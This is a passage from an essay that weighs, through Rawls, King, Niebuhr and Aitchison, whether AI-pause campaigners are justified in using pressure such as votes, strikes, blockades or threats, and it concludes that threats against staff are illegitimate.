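The companies don't fully control politics either. They have far better access to British ministers than campaigners do, but their best-funded American campaign group had poor election results. Aitchison distinguishes people whom a political system excludes from people who merely lost a vote and could win the next one. American supporters of a pause are in the second group, unless AI kills them before the next vote.

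Because of that proviso, the complaint about slowness is stronger than the complaint about capture. Even a law passed next spring might take effect too late if Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could be dangerous. Rawls accepts that in extreme cases people needn't try every legal method first. King wrote that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". But he was writing on behalf of many people whom Alabama stopped from voting, in answer to people who wanted him to tolerate a wrong that anyone could see. Most AI campaigners can vote, and they are asking others to act on a forecast.

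Urgency alone also can't justify forcing a decision, because too many people can claim it. Someone who believes that abortion clinics kill children can use the same reasoning to blockade them. An AI campaigner who would condemn that blockade needs another reason to think her own is different. She could point out that many experts share her fear and that most Americans want AI to slow down. Those differences are relevant, but they make a stronger case for slowing AI than for a permanent ban, which has less support.

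Whether the pressure is proportionate depends on the tactic. A fair test would cover whether the burden falls mainly on the people creating the risk, whether a milder tactic would work as well, and whether anyone could undo the harm if the campaigners turned out to be wrong.

### The case for relying on persuasion

Pressure works as well for a false belief as for a true one, as the campaign against GM crops shows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 movements each warn of a different danger and 30 of them are right. Officials who act only when an argument convinces them accept 60% of the true warnings and 30% of the false ones. They act on 18 true warnings and 21 false ones, so 46% of their actions are justified. If officials instead respond only to pressure, and half of all movements, right or wrong, can apply enough of it, they act on 15 true warnings and 35 false ones. Only 30%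 of their actions are justified, which is no better than choosing movements at random.

But this advantage depends on officials hearing both sides fairly. If industry lobbyists talked officials out of half the true warnings they would otherwise have accepted, officials would act on 9 true warnings and 21 false ones. The share of true warnings would be 30% again, so the benefit of relying on argument would disappear.

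Campaigners can also reply that pausing unnecessarily is a much less serious mistake than failing to prevent extinction, because governments can lift a pause but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to accept some risk of being wrong. But an unnecessary pause could still do irreversible harm, since people might die waiting for a medicine it delayed.

A movement could be right about the danger and still force through the wrong remedy. Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. An AI that escaped control would be only one version of the problem. If he is right, a pause that ended once engineers knew how to make AI obedient would end too early, and making AI obedient might even bring the danger sooner.

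Nielsen also thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then wrongly dismiss extinction risk altogether. A movement that needs crowds will be tempted to make this worse by telling one frightening story, because several uncertain ones don't fit on a placard. It will also be tempted to exaggerate. If a march grows when speakers say that extinction is certain, an honest speaker who says 10% will seem disloyal.

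Aitchison allows movements some hyperbole to get attention, but not lies about basic facts in public debate, because citizens need those facts to decide for themselves. AI campaigners have a practical reason to be stricter. Few voters can check a claim about superintelligence, so they have to trust whoever makes it, and one proven falsehood could do lasting damage to that trust. AI companies exaggerate too, but they can survive a loss of trust more easily, since people will still buy a product that works.

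Some people in AI safety fear that nobody could steer a mass movement once it existed. Members might start campaigning to ban AI art, or turn a demand for a treaty into hostility towards China. King's campaign shows that leaders can sometimes hold people back, since he postponed a boycott when his supporters were ready for it. But his volunteers had trained together and belonged to established organisations. Tens of thousands of people who filled in a form during a frightening week in September would be much harder to direct.

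Aitchison wants coercive movements to answer to the people they affect, so that they don't become another source of unaccountable power. A worldwide halt would affect nearly everyone, and no campaign group can hold elections among eight billion people. The best substitute is to demand that elected governments set the terms of a pause and have the power to end it. That would also protect the public from a movement that refused to stop after it had won.

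Hostility could also drive away the movement's best witnesses. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* urges campaigners to denounce everyone at companies trying to build superintelligence, including safety researchers, whose work it regards as public relations. It suggests that people in AI safety hold back because the employees are their friends and housemates and resemble them. That is probably partly true, and friendship is a bad reason to excuse dangerous work. But Evan Hubinger is one of those safety researchers, and his warning did more for PauseAI UK than years of marches. An engineer who notices something alarming needs people she can trust outside the company, and she is unlikely to trust those who have called her evil.

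A movement can put heavy pressure on a company without treating its staff this way. King called the clergymen who criticised him "men of genuine good will" in a letter defending a campaign designed to cost local merchants their Easter sales.

None of these objections shows that campaigners should rely on persuasion alone when companies don't. An industry that funds adverts against a legislator is also forcing a decision. If only one side gives up pressure, the other side will get the decision it wants, whatever the quality of its arguments. But Aitchison warns that activists who say all politics is coercion, and so don't justify their own, have no grounds to complain when a corporation does the same. A better defence is that the activists' pressure offsets the industry's, though this defence weakens as the activists become more powerful.

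Elections show that almost nobody objects in principle to forcing a decision. People accept threats to vote a politician out because each voter has one vote, everyone knows the rules beforehand, and the losers can try again. A lawful campaign to make politicians follow a majority that wants slower AI comes close to meeting these conditions, but a small group that shut down the industry until it got a permanent ban would fall far short of them, even if it was right about the risk.

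### A vote, a strike, a blockade and a threat

The four writers would probably judge particular tactics as follows. None of them was writing about AI.

| Tactic | Rawls | King | Niebuhr | Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting out an opponent of a pause | Ordinary politics | Acceptable; he postponed protests for an election | A mild form of coercion | Acceptable, and preferable where it works |
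| A lawful strike by AI researchers | Outside his theory, since it is legal | Acceptable after negotiation fails | Coercive, but better than violence | Acceptable if it offsets the company's power |
| A peaceful blockade of an AI office | Hard to justify over a disputed risk | Possible after negotiation and preparation, if protesters accept the penalty | Depends on its likely results | Possible if argument can't work because of the industry's power |
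| A threat to hurt staff | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Not ruled out absolutely, but likely to do more harm than good | Unacceptable |

Voting needs less justification than any other way of forcing a decision. Voters can still elect someone who will do great damage, and Americans can vote for risks that fall on the rest of the world.

Researchers who strike are refusing to do work they think is dangerous, and they would be entitled to refuse even if nobody agreed with them. The company can still reject their demand and accept the consequences. Aitchison thinks this matters because pressure that leaves the target a choice still treats him as someone who can respond to reasons. But a lawful strike can do serious harm, and Aitchison accepts that one by ambulance workers may cause more suffering than many violent acts. If AI researchers strike, the people who monitor running systems for break-outs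 should probably stay at work.

A blockade takes away other people's choices more directly, and the longer it lasts, the more it takes away. For Aitchison, blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, while blocking it for a week is coercion. By that standard, Stop AI's Saturday blockade of OpenAI was barely coercive. That makes it easier to defend, but as speech rather than as the forcing its organisers wanted. The protesters also acted openly, and Wynd Kaufmyn was due to serve her sentence in August 2026, according to Al Bawaba. Both Rawls and King would count that in her favour. To justify a blockade that shut the company for weeks, she would need a much better reason for not waiting for Congress.

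Threatening to hurt people is illegitimate on almost every ground. It frightens them instead of giving them reasons, and nobody can undo an injury if the movement turns out to be wrong. Aitchison, the most permissive of the four about property damage, thinks animal-rights activists may sometimes be justified in freeing laboratory animals or vandalising equipment, but not in sending scientists threatening letters or turning up at their homes.

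Aitchison does allow some violence in self-defence, but his examples are of people resisting immediate force, such as migrants fighting off an immigration officer. A frightened activist might claim the same exception against a company head whose product might cause a catastrophe in the future. But the company head isn't attacking anyone in that sense, and there is still time to stop him by law.
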